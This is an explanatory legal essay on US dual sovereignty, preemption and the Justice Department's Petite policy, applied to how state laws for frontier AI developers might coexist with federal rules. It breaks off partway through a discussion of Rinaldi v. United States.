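# Dual sovereignty in US criminal law as a model for state and federal AI safety rules

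## How federal and state law can cover the same conduct

Under the dual sovereignty rule in US criminal law, a state and the federal government count as separate lawmakers, so one act that breaks a law of each is two offences, and both governments may prosecute it. Federal prosecutors leave most crime to the states, and the two sets of criminal statutes have overlapped for generations. State and federal rules on artificial intelligence (AI) may come to overlap in a similar way. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the companies that train the most capable AI models, and members of Congress have drafted federal rules for the same companies. Whether criminal law shows how state and federal AI rules could coexist depends on how the Constitution divides power between the two governments.

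### Two governments over the same people

Each state has a general power to govern, called the police power, which covers rules for public health, safety and welfare, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Preemption* (2023). A state legislature can outlaw burglary or require landlords to fit smoke alarms without a clause in the federal Constitution authorising it.

Congress may legislate only under the powers that the Constitution lists, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. In practice the listed powers are broad, mainly because they include the power to regulate commerce among the states. Congress has used that power to regulate handgun sales and the labels on generic drugs, and it would presumably use it for AI models that companies sell nationwide. The federal and state governments can therefore regulate most of the same subjects.

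The framers intended the overlap. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress mostly had to act upon the states rather than govern people directly. The Constitutional Convention rejected plans to keep this arrangement. Under the Constitution, as the Supreme Court described it in *Printz v. United States* (1997), the state and federal governments exercise concurrent authority over the people, and neither has to work through the other.

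Under the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", judges must apply a valid federal law over a state law that conflicts with it. The clause gives Congress no extra power to legislate, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), a case about sports betting. It applies only where Congress has already used one of its listed powers.

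### Punishing twice and surviving at all

Two legal questions are easy to run together here, and the comparison with AI depends on keeping them apart.

A state and the federal government may each punish the same act. The Fifth Amendment's protection against double jeopardy bars putting a person "twice in jeopardy" for the same offence, but the Supreme Court has long held that this does not prevent a federal trial after a state conviction for the same act. It reaffirmed the point in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). According to the summary at Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the Court reasoned that a law defines an offence and a sovereign makes the law, so the laws of two sovereigns create two offences.

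The other question is whether federal law displaces, or preempts, a state's rule once Congress has legislated on the subject. Preemption concerns the rule itself rather than any particular defendant, and it logically comes first because a state cannot prosecute anyone under a preempted statute.

Federal law requires foreign nationals to carry a registration document and makes failure to do so a misdemeanour. Arizona made the same failure a state misdemeanour. Double jeopardy was no obstacle, because breaking the laws of two sovereigns counts as two offences. But in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down the state provision, even though it copied the federal duty, because Congress had taken over the whole subject of registering foreign nationals. Dual sovereignty therefore allows a state and the federal government to punish the same conduct, but it does not protect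 state AI laws from being displaced by federal law.

"Dual sovereignty" has two meanings. In *Printz* and *Murphy* the justices use it for the whole system of two governments, while criminal lawyers usually mean the narrower rule that one act can be two offences if it breaks both state and federal law. That rule lets both governments prosecute the same act, but a court can't use it to decide which state laws Congress meant to leave in force.

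### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is express when Congress states in a statute that it displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Field preemption applies without such a clause when federal rules cover a subject so completely, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that courts infer that Congress left the states no room, as with Arizona's registration crime. Conflict preemption applies when state law conflicts with federal law. The standard example is a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law against selling avocados with less than 8%, since no seller could obey both.

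The reach of an express preemption clause depends heavily on its wording. The Court reads "related to" broadly, and under the airline statute it blocked state officials from enforcing guidelines on fare advertisements. It reads the federal railroad safety statute more narrowly, because that clause displaces state rules only where a federal regulation is already "covering" their subject. After one collision at a crossing, federal speed limits barred a claim that the train had been going too fast, but a claim about inadequate warning devices could proceed.

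A third formula bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. A clause of this type in the meat inspection statute preempted some California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both governments. But the Court has read similar clauses to allow state duties that match federal ones, and to let states add a damages remedy that federal law lacks. If Congress put this formula into an AI statute, a state could presumably enforce a reporting duty identical to the federal one, with its own penalties, but not a stricter one.

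Field preemption is harsher, because it removes even state laws that repeat or support the federal scheme. Judges are wary of it for that reason, and a long and detailed federal statute does not by itself occupy a field. Federal law does occupy the field of nuclear safety, but the Congressional Research Service lists several state laws that survived beside it. California could block new reactors until a state agency was satisfied about waste disposal, because the state's concern was economic. An employee contaminated with plutonium could keep punitive damages, and a whistleblower could sue a nuclear laboratory for retaliation.

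In the whistleblower case, *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990), the Court also remarked, without needing to decide the point, that generally applicable criminal laws, which bind everyone rather than a single industry, are unlikely to fall inside the nuclear field. The same distinction decided *Oneok, Inc. v. Learjet, Inc.* (2015), where state antitrust claims against gas pipelines survived because the antitrust law applied to all businesses. This distinction helps a state that wants to charge an AI company with fraud or manslaughter, but it is much less help in defending a statute written only for AI companies.

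Conflict preemption can also apply when a company could obey both laws, if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Massachusetts once restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, while Congress had its own sanctions on the country. The state pointed out that both laws had the same goal. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court still held that federal law preempted the state law, because Congress had chosen a certain amount of pressure and Massachusetts was adding more. A state can therefore lose a law because it pursues a federal aim more vigorously than Congress does, so supporters of stricter state AI rules have more reason to fear this branch of the doctrine than any other. Justice Thomas wants the Court to abandon it because it lets judges strike down state laws based on purposes that appear nowhere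 in a statute's text. Justice Gorsuch agrees, but as of 2023 theirs was a minority view.

### Presumptions, savings clauses, floors and ceilings

Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Court has had a rule of thumb called the presumption against preemption. Judges are supposed to assume that a federal statute leaves the states' historic police powers alone unless displacing them was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". Safety is at the core of those powers, so the presumption ought to help state AI laws.

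A lawyer defending a state AI statute would certainly invoke the presumption against preemption, but would be unwise to rely on it. The Supreme Court has called the presumption a cornerstone in some cases and decided others without mentioning it. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply to express preemption clauses at all, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how far that goes. It is also unclear whether the presumption applies where the federal government has long regulated a subject. In a 2000 case on maritime commerce the Court declined to start from the presumption, but in a 2009 case on drug labels it applied the presumption despite a century of federal regulation.

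Congress can settle the matter more firmly with a savings clause, a provision that specifies which state laws a federal statute leaves in force. Even then, a court may bar a state claim that the clause appears to protect. The federal car safety statute provides that meeting federal standards does not exempt anyone from liability under the common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the plaintiff argued that Honda had been negligent in selling a car without a driver's airbag. The Court concluded, based on the savings clause, that the statute did not expressly bar the claim, but held that the claim was barred anyway as an obstacle to federal policy. Regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among several kinds of restraint so that costs would fall and buyers would get used to airbags gradually, and a state verdict requiring airbags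 would have removed that choice.

In effect, the car safety rule was both a floor and a ceiling. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. The federal statute on electronic payments and gift cards sets an explicit floor by providing that a state law is not inconsistent with it merely because the state law gives consumers more protection. A federal ceiling stops states from going further. In *Geier*, the Court found a ceiling in the regulators' reasons for the rule, although the statute's text did not supply one. Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.*, it considered a rule that gave carmakers a choice of rear seatbelts, decided that preserving the choice was not a significant federal objective, and let the state claim go ahead. So whether an option in a federal rule acts as a ceiling depends on how much the regulators cared about keeping it.

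Where Congress has passed no statute on a subject and no agency has made binding rules, states face no federal minimum or maximum standard. Other limits may still apply to a state law, such as the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce and use to strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce.

### What Washington may not order states to do

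Congress may override a state's law, but it may not give the state orders. Lawyers call this limit the rule against commandeering.

*Printz* arose from the Brady Act of 1993, which set up a national system of background checks for handgun buyers. Until the system was ready, the Act required local chief law enforcement officers to make a reasonable effort, within five business days, to find out whether a sale would be illegal. Sheriffs from Montana and Arizona objected to this duty, and the Court agreed that the federal government may not compel state officers to run a federal programme, even if the task is routine and temporary.

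*Murphy* extended the rule from commands to prohibitions. A federal statute forbade states to authorise sports betting, and New Jersey repealed part of its own ban. The statute's defenders distinguished this from ordering states to act, but the Court called the distinction empty because Congress was dictating to a legislature either way. The Court also gave a practical reason that applies beyond gambling. When Congress regulates people directly, it has to pay for enforcement and answer to voters for the results. When it makes states do the work, voters can no longer tell whom to blame.

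Congress may still invite states to help carry out federal law. The Court contrasted the betting statute with a federal law on surface coal mining, which let each state either run the federal programme itself or leave it to federal officials. The anticommandeering rule also leaves express preemption intact. The airline statute is phrased as an order to states, but the Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to set fares and routes free of state control. Every valid preemption clause must likewise regulate private parties or confer rights on them. Congress therefore could not order California's officials to enforce a federal AI safety statute, or simply forbid the state's legislature to pass AI bills, but it could give developers a right to train and release models subject only to federal rules. That test may not be hard to pass, since the airline statute met it while mostly removing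 federal regulation.

### The comparison with AI

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, usually defined in law as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California, New York and Illinois now require these companies to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, among other duties. In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring judged in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three states had in effect created a national standard. Congress has not passed a comparable statute.

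The argument for using criminal law as the model is that Americans have lived for a century under overlapping state and federal criminal codes, with prison at stake. Robbing a bank or selling heroin, for example, breaks both state and federal law. The Constitution allows both governments to punish, federal prosecutors mostly hold back, and the federal bank robbery statute has not abolished the state crime of robbery. Preventing deaths and large-scale damage from AI is as clear a use of the police power as preventing robbery, and a country with fifty-one definitions of theft can tolerate a few overlapping rules about safety reports. The burden on companies also looks modest, since the three state statutes have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

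No published source appears to compare dual sovereignty with state and federal AI safety rules at length. The nearest arguments are about how to divide authority over AI in general. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI, relying mainly on the history of earlier technologies, wants Congress to act in stages over several years, displacing narrow categories of state law as problems appear. In *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, proposed dividing authority by subject. The federal government would lead on national security and cybersecurity, while states would keep their common law of fraud and negligence and their control over data centres. Although Beier defends state authority, he treats state safety laws for large AI systems as temporary, to be replaced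 if Congress passes something similar.

Others doubt that states should regulate frontier models at all. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argued that a state's authority ends at its border and that no state, however large, may take on the federal government's role. This objection weakens the comparison with criminal law, because an Ohio robbery conviction changes nothing for people in Texas, whereas a California rule about how a company must manage a model's risks affects a product used in every state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when Congress preempted state laws on emerging technologies, it was generally trying to keep a national industry from fragmenting, to stop outlier states from setting the rules for everyone, or to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. All of these reasons plausibly apply to frontier AI, though hardly any apply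 to robbery. The same study found that Congress does not typically displace state law without putting a federal rule in its place.

According to Just Security, the White House framework would let states keep their traditional police powers but confine them to generally applicable laws, such as those that prevent fraud or protect children. Under that approach, state prosecutors could still charge AI companies under those laws, but the three statutes written for frontier developers could not remain in force.

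## Gamble v. United States: two prosecutions for one gun

In 2019, the Supreme Court upheld the dual sovereignty rule against a direct challenge from Terance Gamble, whom Alabama and the federal government had both convicted of possessing the same handgun.

### The traffic stop

In November 2015 a police officer in Mobile, Alabama, pulled Gamble over for a damaged headlight. The officer smelled marijuana, searched the car and found a loaded 9-mm handgun. Gamble had previously been convicted of second-degree robbery, and Alabama forbids anyone convicted of a violent crime to own or possess a firearm. He pleaded guilty in state court to possessing the gun and to a drug charge. The court sentenced him to ten years in prison and suspended all but one year.

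Federal prosecutors then indicted him for the same gun possession under a federal statute that bars anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison from having firearms. Gamble asked the federal trial court to dismiss the charge as a second prosecution for one offence. The court refused because precedent treated charges brought by different sovereigns as different offences. Gamble pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal that ruling. He received 46 months in prison and three years of supervised release. By Justice Ginsburg's account, the federal case added nearly three years to his time in prison. She and Justice Gorsuch inferred that federal prosecutors had thought Alabama's sentence too light.

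If either government had brought both cases, the second would have violated the Fifth Amendment. Gamble argued that splitting the cases between two governments should make no difference. In June 2019 the Supreme Court rejected his argument by seven votes to two.

### How one gun became two offences

Justice Alito's majority opinion starts from the wording of the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being "twice put in jeopardy" for "the same offence", not for the same act or conduct. When the states ratified the amendment in 1791, lawyers understood an offence to be the breaking of a law. A legal dictionary of 1792 defined it as an act committed against the law, or one "omitted where the law requires it". Because each law belongs to the sovereign that made it, Gamble committed two offences by keeping one gun, one under Alabama law and one under federal law.

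Dual sovereignty applies even if the two laws are identical. Within a single government's criminal code, courts use a test from *Blockburger v. United States* (1932): two crimes count as separate offences only if each requires proof of a fact that the other does not. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the Alabama and federal gun crimes would be one offence under that test if a single legislature had written both, but this did not change the result. Alito objected to the usual description of dual sovereignty as an exception to the double jeopardy rule because, on his reading, Gamble was never prosecuted twice for the same offence.

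Alito also argued that two governments can have different reasons to punish one act. In an example the Court first used in 1852, an assault on a federal marshal obstructs federal legal process and also breaks the peace of the state where it happens. If someone murders an American abroad, the foreign country wants to keep order on its own territory, while the United States wants to protect its nationals and may not trust the foreign court.

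Two distinct interests are harder to find in Gamble's own case, since both governments wanted to keep guns away from people with serious convictions. But the majority's rule does not require prosecutors to prove a distinct interest. The rule follows from the word "offence", and the discussion of interests explains why the result is tolerable.

### From counterfeit coins to tribal law

The doctrine grew slowly. In *Fox v. Ohio* (1847), Ohio had prosecuted someone for passing counterfeit coins. The defendant argued that states could not punish counterfeiting because Congress already could, and one person might then face two trials for one offence. The Court disagreed, and in two more cases over the next five years it repeated that a state and the federal government could both punish the same act. As Gorsuch later stressed, none of the three cases involved an actual second prosecution.

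In *United States v. Lanza* (1922), a Prohibition case, federal prosecutors charged the defendants with making, transporting and possessing alcohol after Washington State had already prosecuted them over it. The defendants argued that both governments drew their power from the same source, the Eighteenth Amendment. The Court held that each was exercising its own sovereignty, and that an act both had made a crime "may be punished by each".

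In 1959 the Supreme Court allowed successive state and federal prosecutions in either order. *Bartkus v. Illinois* upheld, five to four, a state conviction for the same conduct after a federal jury had acquitted the defendant. *Abbate v. United States* allowed, six to three, a federal prosecution after a state one. *Bartkus* left room for an exception where one government's prosecution is "a sham and a cover" for the other's. Appeals courts have read that exception narrowly, so ordinary cooperation between state and federal prosecutors does not trigger it. *Heath v. Alabama* (1985) extended the rule to prosecutions by two states, which count as separate sovereigns from each other as well as from the federal government.

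None of these cases settled what makes a government separate, a question the Supreme Court took up in *Puerto Rico v. Sanchez Valle* (2016). Puerto Rico had charged two men with selling firearms without a licence, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules against Puerto Rico in double jeopardy case* (2016), and the justices had to decide whether Puerto Rico and the United States could both prosecute them for the same conduct. The test is the "ultimate source" of the power to prosecute, so it did not matter that Puerto Rico has its own constitution and legislature and writes its own criminal code. Its power to prosecute goes back to Congress, which authorised Puerto Rico to write its constitution through a statute known as Public Law 600. *Fifth Amendment* (2016), a commentary in the Harvard Law Review, notes that this historical fact decided the case. A Puerto Rican prosecution and a federal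 one therefore come from a single sovereign, and the second is barred if the crimes are equivalent.

Cities fail the same test because they get their powers from their states. States pass it easily, and Native American tribes also pass because they governed themselves before Europeans arrived, and Congress has limited their power but did not create it.

In Denezpi's case, three years after Gamble's, one government made the law and another enforced it. Merle Denezpi, a member of the Navajo Nation, forced a woman to have sex with him in a house on the Ute Mountain Ute Reservation in Colorado. The Ute Mountain Ute Tribe has a penal code but no court system, so it relies on one of the few remaining courts that the federal Interior Department runs for tribes without their own. Denezpi pleaded guilty there to assault and battery under the tribal code and served 140 days. Six months later a federal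 grand jury indicted him for aggravated sexual abuse, and after a trial he received 30 years.

Denezpi argued that federal officials had prosecuted him both times. In *Denezpi v. United States* (2022), Justice Barrett wrote for a six-justice majority that this would not matter even if it were true. The tribe had enacted the first law and Congress the second, so there were two offences. Gorsuch dissented again. He thought both convictions were for federal crimes, because the first rested on a federal regulation that adopts approved tribal ordinances into federal law. The majority declined to decide that point because nobody had argued it.

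After *Denezpi*, the dual-sovereignty doctrine depends on who enacted the law. For AI, that matters most under concurrent enforcement, where state and federal officials enforce the same federal statute. If Congress created an AI crime and let state prosecutors charge it, there would be one law and one offence, and a conviction obtained by either government should bar the other from trying the same violation again. The Court has read *Houston v. Moore* (1820), a militia case, to mean that a state and the federal government may not both try a defendant for an offence against the United States. A separate California crime would be a different offence, even if its text copied the federal statute, so both governments could prosecute.

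### The dissents and the replies

Gorsuch thought that most English speakers would say Gamble had been tried twice for the same offence. He accepted that an offence is a transgression of law, but pointed out that two statutes can punish a single transgression. The Court already accepts this when Congress writes both statutes, and the *Blockburger* test exists to identify such cases. He saw no reason in the Constitution's text why the answer should change when the statutes come from different legislatures. In 1786 a committee of the Continental Congress had warned that "thirteen separate authorities" might set different penalties "for the same offence", a phrase that makes little sense if an offence is specific to one sovereign. The majority called the founding-era examples "not very telling", partly because some came from outside the law, but that is a weak reason to discount a committee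 writing about customs penalties.

Both dissenters also noted that the first Congress voted down a proposal to add the words "by any law of the United States" after "the same offence". The added words would have barred only repeated federal prosecutions. Alito replied that a rejected draft is poor evidence of what a different, adopted text meant to the public. He added that the founders had complained in the Declaration of Independence about mock trials that shielded British troops from punishment for murder, so they were unlikely to have wanted foreign acquittals to bind American courts.

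Much of the case depended on what had happened to a man named Hutchinson. He was charged in England in 1677 with a murder committed in Portugal, or possibly Spain, and later judges and treatise writers reported that an acquittal abroad had saved him from an English trial. No report of that outcome survives, only one sentence on his failed application for bail. Alito traced the later accounts back to a litigant's argument in a dispute over a ship, and found no reported decision from before the Fifth Amendment that barred a second prosecution by a different sovereign. Gorsuch answered that treatises had repeated the rule against such prosecutions for generations, and that the government had found no common-law authority from before the amendment approving one.

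Because the record was so thin, the burden of proof mattered a great deal. The majority required historical evidence that was at least "better than middling" to overturn 170 years of precedent. Justice Thomas had joined Ginsburg in 2016 in questioning the doctrine, but after studying the history he concluded that it did not support their doubts.

Ginsburg objected mainly to the idea of two sovereigns. She argued that in the United States the people are sovereign, and they make up one nation under one Constitution. State and federal governments are both the people's agents, in her view, and should not achieve together what neither may do alone. Alito accepted that the people are sovereign but denied that they had given all their authority to a single government. Chief Justice Marshall had relied on the difference between the people of one state and the people of all the states when he held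 in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) that a state could not tax the national bank.

The dissenters pointed to two changes since the 1950s. When the Court decided *Bartkus* and *Abbate*, the double jeopardy clause bound only the federal government, but since 1969 it has bound the states too. Federal criminal law has also spread into subjects that used to belong to the states. Gorsuch cited an estimate of more than 4,500 federal criminal statutes. The majority replied that binding the states to the clause did not change what "offence" means in it, and that the growth of federal crimes would justify changing the doctrine only if it had been wrong from the start.

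Both sides expected that abolishing the rule would affect few cases. Prosecutors can usually find a second charge with different elements, which *Blockburger* permits. Laws in more than half of the states already forbid some second prosecutions, and the Justice Department's Petite policy limits federal prosecutions after a state case.

The exchange most relevant to AI was brief. The dissenters said that the Constitution divides power to protect liberty, so the division cannot justify a second sentence. Alito answered that overlapping powers often produce "two layers of regulation", as with taxation, gambling, alcohol and marijuana. Ginsburg called the comparison inapt in a footnote, because the Constitution guarantees against successive prosecutions but "contains no guarantee against dual regulation". Gorsuch agreed that each government may regulate those subjects separately. So even if Gamble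 had won, a state and Congress could both have regulated the same AI developer, unless Congress had displaced the state's law.

### Two fines for one lapse

If California and the federal government each fined a developer for failing to report the same safety incident, a government lawyer could defend the second fine without citing *Gamble*. The double jeopardy clause covers only criminal punishment, and the frontier AI statutes rely on civil penalties.

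The leading authority on whether a civil penalty bars a later prosecution is the Supreme Court's *Hudson v. United States* (1997). John Hudson controlled two small banks in western Oklahoma. Federal bank regulators concluded that he and two colleagues had arranged loans to other people that were really for Hudson, who needed the money to recover bank stock he had pledged on defaulted loans. The three men settled by paying $16,500, $15,000 and $12,500, and each agreed to stay out of banking unless regulators gave permission. Three years later federal prosecutors indicted them over the same loans. Both actions were federal, so the prosecutors could not rely on dual sovereignty. The Court still allowed the prosecution because the earlier penalties were civil.

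Courts decide whether a penalty is civil in two steps. They look first at what the legislature called it, expressly or by implication. They then consider whether the scheme is so punitive in purpose or effect that it amounts to a criminal penalty despite the label, and they require "the clearest proof" before saying so. Seven factors guide the second step:

- whether the sanction imposes a disability or restraint on the person
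- whether it has historically been regarded as punishment
- whether it applies only on proof of a guilty state of mind
- whether it promotes retribution and deterrence
- whether the conduct is already a crime
- whether some other purpose could rationally explain the sanction
- whether it looks excessive for that other purpose

No single factor is decisive, and judges apply the factors to the statute as written rather than to the sum a defendant actually has to pay. The Court readily found the bankers' penalties civil. Governments have collected fixed sums through civil proceedings since the revenue law of 1789. Being barred from banking is nothing like imprisonment, and the regulators did not have to prove bad faith. The penalties were meant partly to deter others, but the Court held that deterrence can also serve civil goals.

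Eight years earlier, the Court had tried a rule more generous to defendants. Irwin Halper had overcharged Medicare by $9 on each of 65 claims, and had been sentenced to two years in prison and fined $5,000. The government then sought civil penalties of about $130,000 for a fraud worth less than $600. In *United States v. Halper* (1989) the Court treated a sanction so far out of proportion to the loss as a second punishment. By 1997 defendants were using *Halper* to contest evictions and the loss of pilots' licences. The Court abandoned *Halper*'s reasoning in *Hudson*. It noted that all civil penalties have some deterrent effect, so a test that exempted only purely remedial sanctions would bring every civil penalty under the Double Jeopardy Clause.

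A money penalty for failing to publish a safety framework or report an incident looks at least as civil as the bankers' penalties in *Hudson*. But courts don't always accept the civil label. In 1994 the Court had found that a Montana tax on dangerous drugs was in effect a second criminal prosecution, and Justice Stevens, writing separately in *Hudson*, warned that a government cannot escape the clause entirely by calling a penalty civil. Still, a developer would gain little by proving that a state AI fine was criminal, because the fine would then count as a state offence and *Gamble* would allow a federal prosecution as well. The clause could bar only a second criminal case by the same government.

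A developer that misses both a California reporting deadline and a federal one has failed to send two reports to two offices. Each violation requires proof of a fact that the other does not, so the two would probably count as separate offences even under the test that Ginsburg and Gorsuch wanted to apply. *Gamble* matters much more for laws that punish harm, such as when a state charges an executive with fraud and federal prosecutors charge the same deception. The criminal-law comparison fits AI most closely in these cases, which don't depend on any AI statute.

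Other parts of the Constitution do limit stacked civil penalties. The Court listed them in *Hudson*, partly to show that people would still have protection after it abandoned *Halper*. The Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses protect against sanctions that are "downright irrational". The Eighth Amendment's Excessive Fines Clause covers civil as well as criminal fines, and since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) it has bound the states too. A developer facing a ruinous state penalty for a late report could challenge it under that clause without pointing to any federal case against it.

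These protections limit the size of a sanction and require it to be rational, but two governments can still each impose a reasonable one. *Hudson* did not settle whether a court judging one government's fine should count what the other has already collected. Legislatures could address the overlap more directly. Many states limit second prosecutions by statute even though *Gamble* allows them, and a state's AI law could similarly subtract any federal fine from the state's own.

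### Both laws have to be valid

In *Gamble*, nobody disputed Alabama's right to have a gun law or argued that the federal ban on felons having guns had displaced it. Gamble sought dismissal only on double jeopardy grounds. In *Lanza*, the state's authority was also secure, because the Eighteenth Amendment expressly gave Congress and the states concurrent power to enforce Prohibition. The dual sovereignty doctrine allows both governments to prosecute when one act breaks two valid laws, so a court has to settle any preemption question first.

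*Fox v. Ohio* came closer to the question that state AI laws will face, since the defendant did argue that Congress's authority over counterfeiting excluded the states. The Court answered that one act can fall within the power of both governments. That precedent is encouraging for a state that legislates on a subject Congress could also regulate, but it is much weaker once Congress has passed a statute that expressly displaces state law or takes over the whole field, as Arizona found with its registration crime. Alito's "two layers of regulation" likewise depend on Congress leaving room for the states, and within its listed powers Congress can choose not to.

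## Federal restraint: the Petite policy and state-legal cannabis

Federal prosecutors could charge many of the crimes that state courts try, but they mostly don't. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) counted 1,254,224 people in US prisons at the end of 2023, with 88% under state authority and 12% under federal authority. The federal population had fallen to 154,093 by the end of 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025*. The states' share of felony convictions is even higher, at 94% in the Office of Justice Programs' *Felony Sentences in State Courts, 2004*. That figure is old, and the difference between the two measures may partly reflect longer federal sentences.

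The federal share varies greatly by offence. The state figures below also come from Mueller and Kluckow and are for the end of 2022. The federal figures are for September 2023. Both sets count people by their most serious offence.

| Most serious offence | State prisoners | Federal prisoners | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 177,458 | 2,415 | 1% |
| Robbery | 115,659 | 3,816 | 3% |
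| Burglary | 71,773 | 241 | 0.3% |
| Fraud | 11,233 | 3,619 | 24% |
| Drugs | 131,352 | 64,649 | 33% |
| Weapons | 47,906 | 30,330 | 39% |
| All offences | 1,039,540 | 143,172 | 12% |

Even the homicide figure probably overstates the federal role, because people convicted of felonies in Washington, D.C., which is not part of any state, serve their sentences in federal prisons. The federal government handles a substantial share of fraud enforcement, and fraud is the category closest to what an AI company might face.

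### How far Congress could go

The Constitution is part of the reason for this division. The Supreme Court has twice struck down federal laws on violence because they exceeded Congress's power over commerce.

In 1992 Alfonso Lopez, a high-school senior, took a handgun to school. Texas charged him under its own law against guns on school premises, then dropped the case the next day because federal agents had charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Court struck down the federal Act by five votes to four, because carrying a gun near a school is not an economic activity and the Act did not require prosecutors to prove any link to interstate commerce. Government lawyers had argued that violent crime harms the economy by raising insurance costs and disrupting education. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied that on this reasoning it was hard to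 think of anything Congress could not regulate.

In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), a Virginia Tech student who accused two football players of rape sued them under the Violence Against Women Act of 1994, which let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court. Congress had gathered extensive evidence of what such violence costs the national economy, which it had not done for guns in schools. The same five justices still struck down the provision, holding that Congress may not regulate noneconomic violent crime based on its combined effect on the economy.

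These cases leave Congress a lot of room to write criminal law. After *Lopez* it passed the school gun ban again, limiting it to guns that have moved in or affect interstate commerce. Nearly every gun has crossed a state line, and federal appeals courts have upheld the new version. Congress could probably reach many more robberies and shootings the same way if it paid for the agents, courts and prisons, but it has mostly preferred to let the states pay.

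*Lopez* and *Morrison* would be even less of an obstacle to a federal AI statute, because training a model and selling access to it is plainly economic activity. States can therefore keep regulating frontier developers only if Congress leaves them room, much as most of their role in criminal law depends on federal choices.

### The Petite policy

A week after the Supreme Court decided *Bartkus* and *Abbate* in 1959, the Justice Department said it would limit its use of the power those cases had confirmed. Attorney General William Rogers told federal prosecutors not to try someone after a state prosecution for the same acts unless the reasons were compelling.

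The policy takes its name from a case that involved no state prosecution. Federal prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged a man named Petite over false statements at deportation hearings in Philadelphia and Baltimore. A second federal court then convicted him over the same conduct. Double jeopardy was the only question before the Supreme Court in *Petite v. United States* (1960), but the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, asked the justices to throw out the second conviction, explaining that the government's general policy was to try offences from a single transaction together. The Court granted the request without deciding the constitutional question.

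The current Petite policy is section 9-2.031 of the Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors, in the part titled *Authority Of The U.S. Attorney In Criminal Division Matters/Prior Approvals*. It applies to a new federal prosecution for substantially the same acts as an earlier state or federal case that ended in a conviction, a guilty plea, an acquittal or certain kinds of dismissal. Because the policy is based on what the defendant did, it gives defendants, through departmental practice, much of what Terance Gamble failed to win as a constitutional right.

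To bring charges after an earlier prosecution, a federal prosecutor must meet three conditions. The case must involve a substantial federal interest, and the earlier prosecution must have left that interest "demonstrably unvindicated". As in any federal case, the prosecutor must also believe that the defendant committed a federal crime and that the admissible evidence will probably be enough for a conviction.

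The second condition is the hardest to meet, because the department presumes that the earlier case satisfied the federal interest whatever its result. If the earlier case failed, a prosecutor can rebut this presumption by pointing to problems such as corruption, intimidation, jurors who disregarded the law, or important evidence that the jury never saw. If it ended in a conviction, the prosecutor can argue that the sentence was manifestly inadequate and that a federal court could impose a much heavier one. The prosecutor can also argue that the charges were too trivial, as when a state prosecutes the killing of a federal official as assault and battery. The presumption can also be overcome whatever happened in state court, but only in rare cases that combine a compelling federal interest, egregious conduct and a manifestly inadequate result.

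Even then, the prosecutor needs permission from an Assistant Attorney General, a senior official who runs one of the Justice Department's divisions. The prosecutor applies using the department's *Dual Prosecution (Petite Policy) Form*. If a prosecutor proceeds without permission, the department commits to asking the court to dismiss the case, unless the Assistant Attorney General finds good reason to approve the prosecution afterward. Under the manual, federal prosecutors should also consult their state counterparts as early as possible, so they can choose one court for the whole matter.

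The killing of Ahmaud Arbery shows how the policy works in a serious case. In February 2020 Travis McMichael, his father Gregory and their neighbour William Bryan chased Arbery, a Black man out running, through a neighbourhood in coastal Georgia, and Travis McMichael shot him dead. A federal grand jury indicted the three men in April 2021. Georgia tried them first, and in November a jury convicted them all of murder. The judge sentenced all three to life in prison, the McMichaels without parole.

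At that point the Petite policy covered the pending federal case, and an Assistant Attorney General had to approve its continuation. The state sentences were already close to the most severe possible. But Georgia had no hate crime statute when Arbery died, and the murder charges did not require jurors to decide whether the men had chased him because he was Black. In February 2022 a federal jury found that they had. The McMichaels received second life sentences and Bryan received 35 years. If the department relied on the last route, it must have considered the state result inadequate because it included no verdict on race, rather than because of the punishment.

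Similarly, if a state convicted an AI company of fraud for lying to customers about a model's safety, federal prosecutors might still see a national security interest that the conviction had not addressed.

### A rule that defendants cannot enforce

*Rinaldi v. United States* (1977) is the Supreme Court's fullest discussion of the policy. Rinaldi joined a plot to rob safe-deposit boxes at a Miami Beach hotel. Florida convicted him and sentenced him to six years. Federal prosecutors charged him over the same plot, and when their first trial ended without a verdict, the judge asked why they needed another. The government's lawyer answered that superiors had ordered a vigorous prosecution because they feared the state convictions might be overturned on appeal. The second jury convicted Rinaldi, and he received 12 years, to run at the same time as the state sentence.

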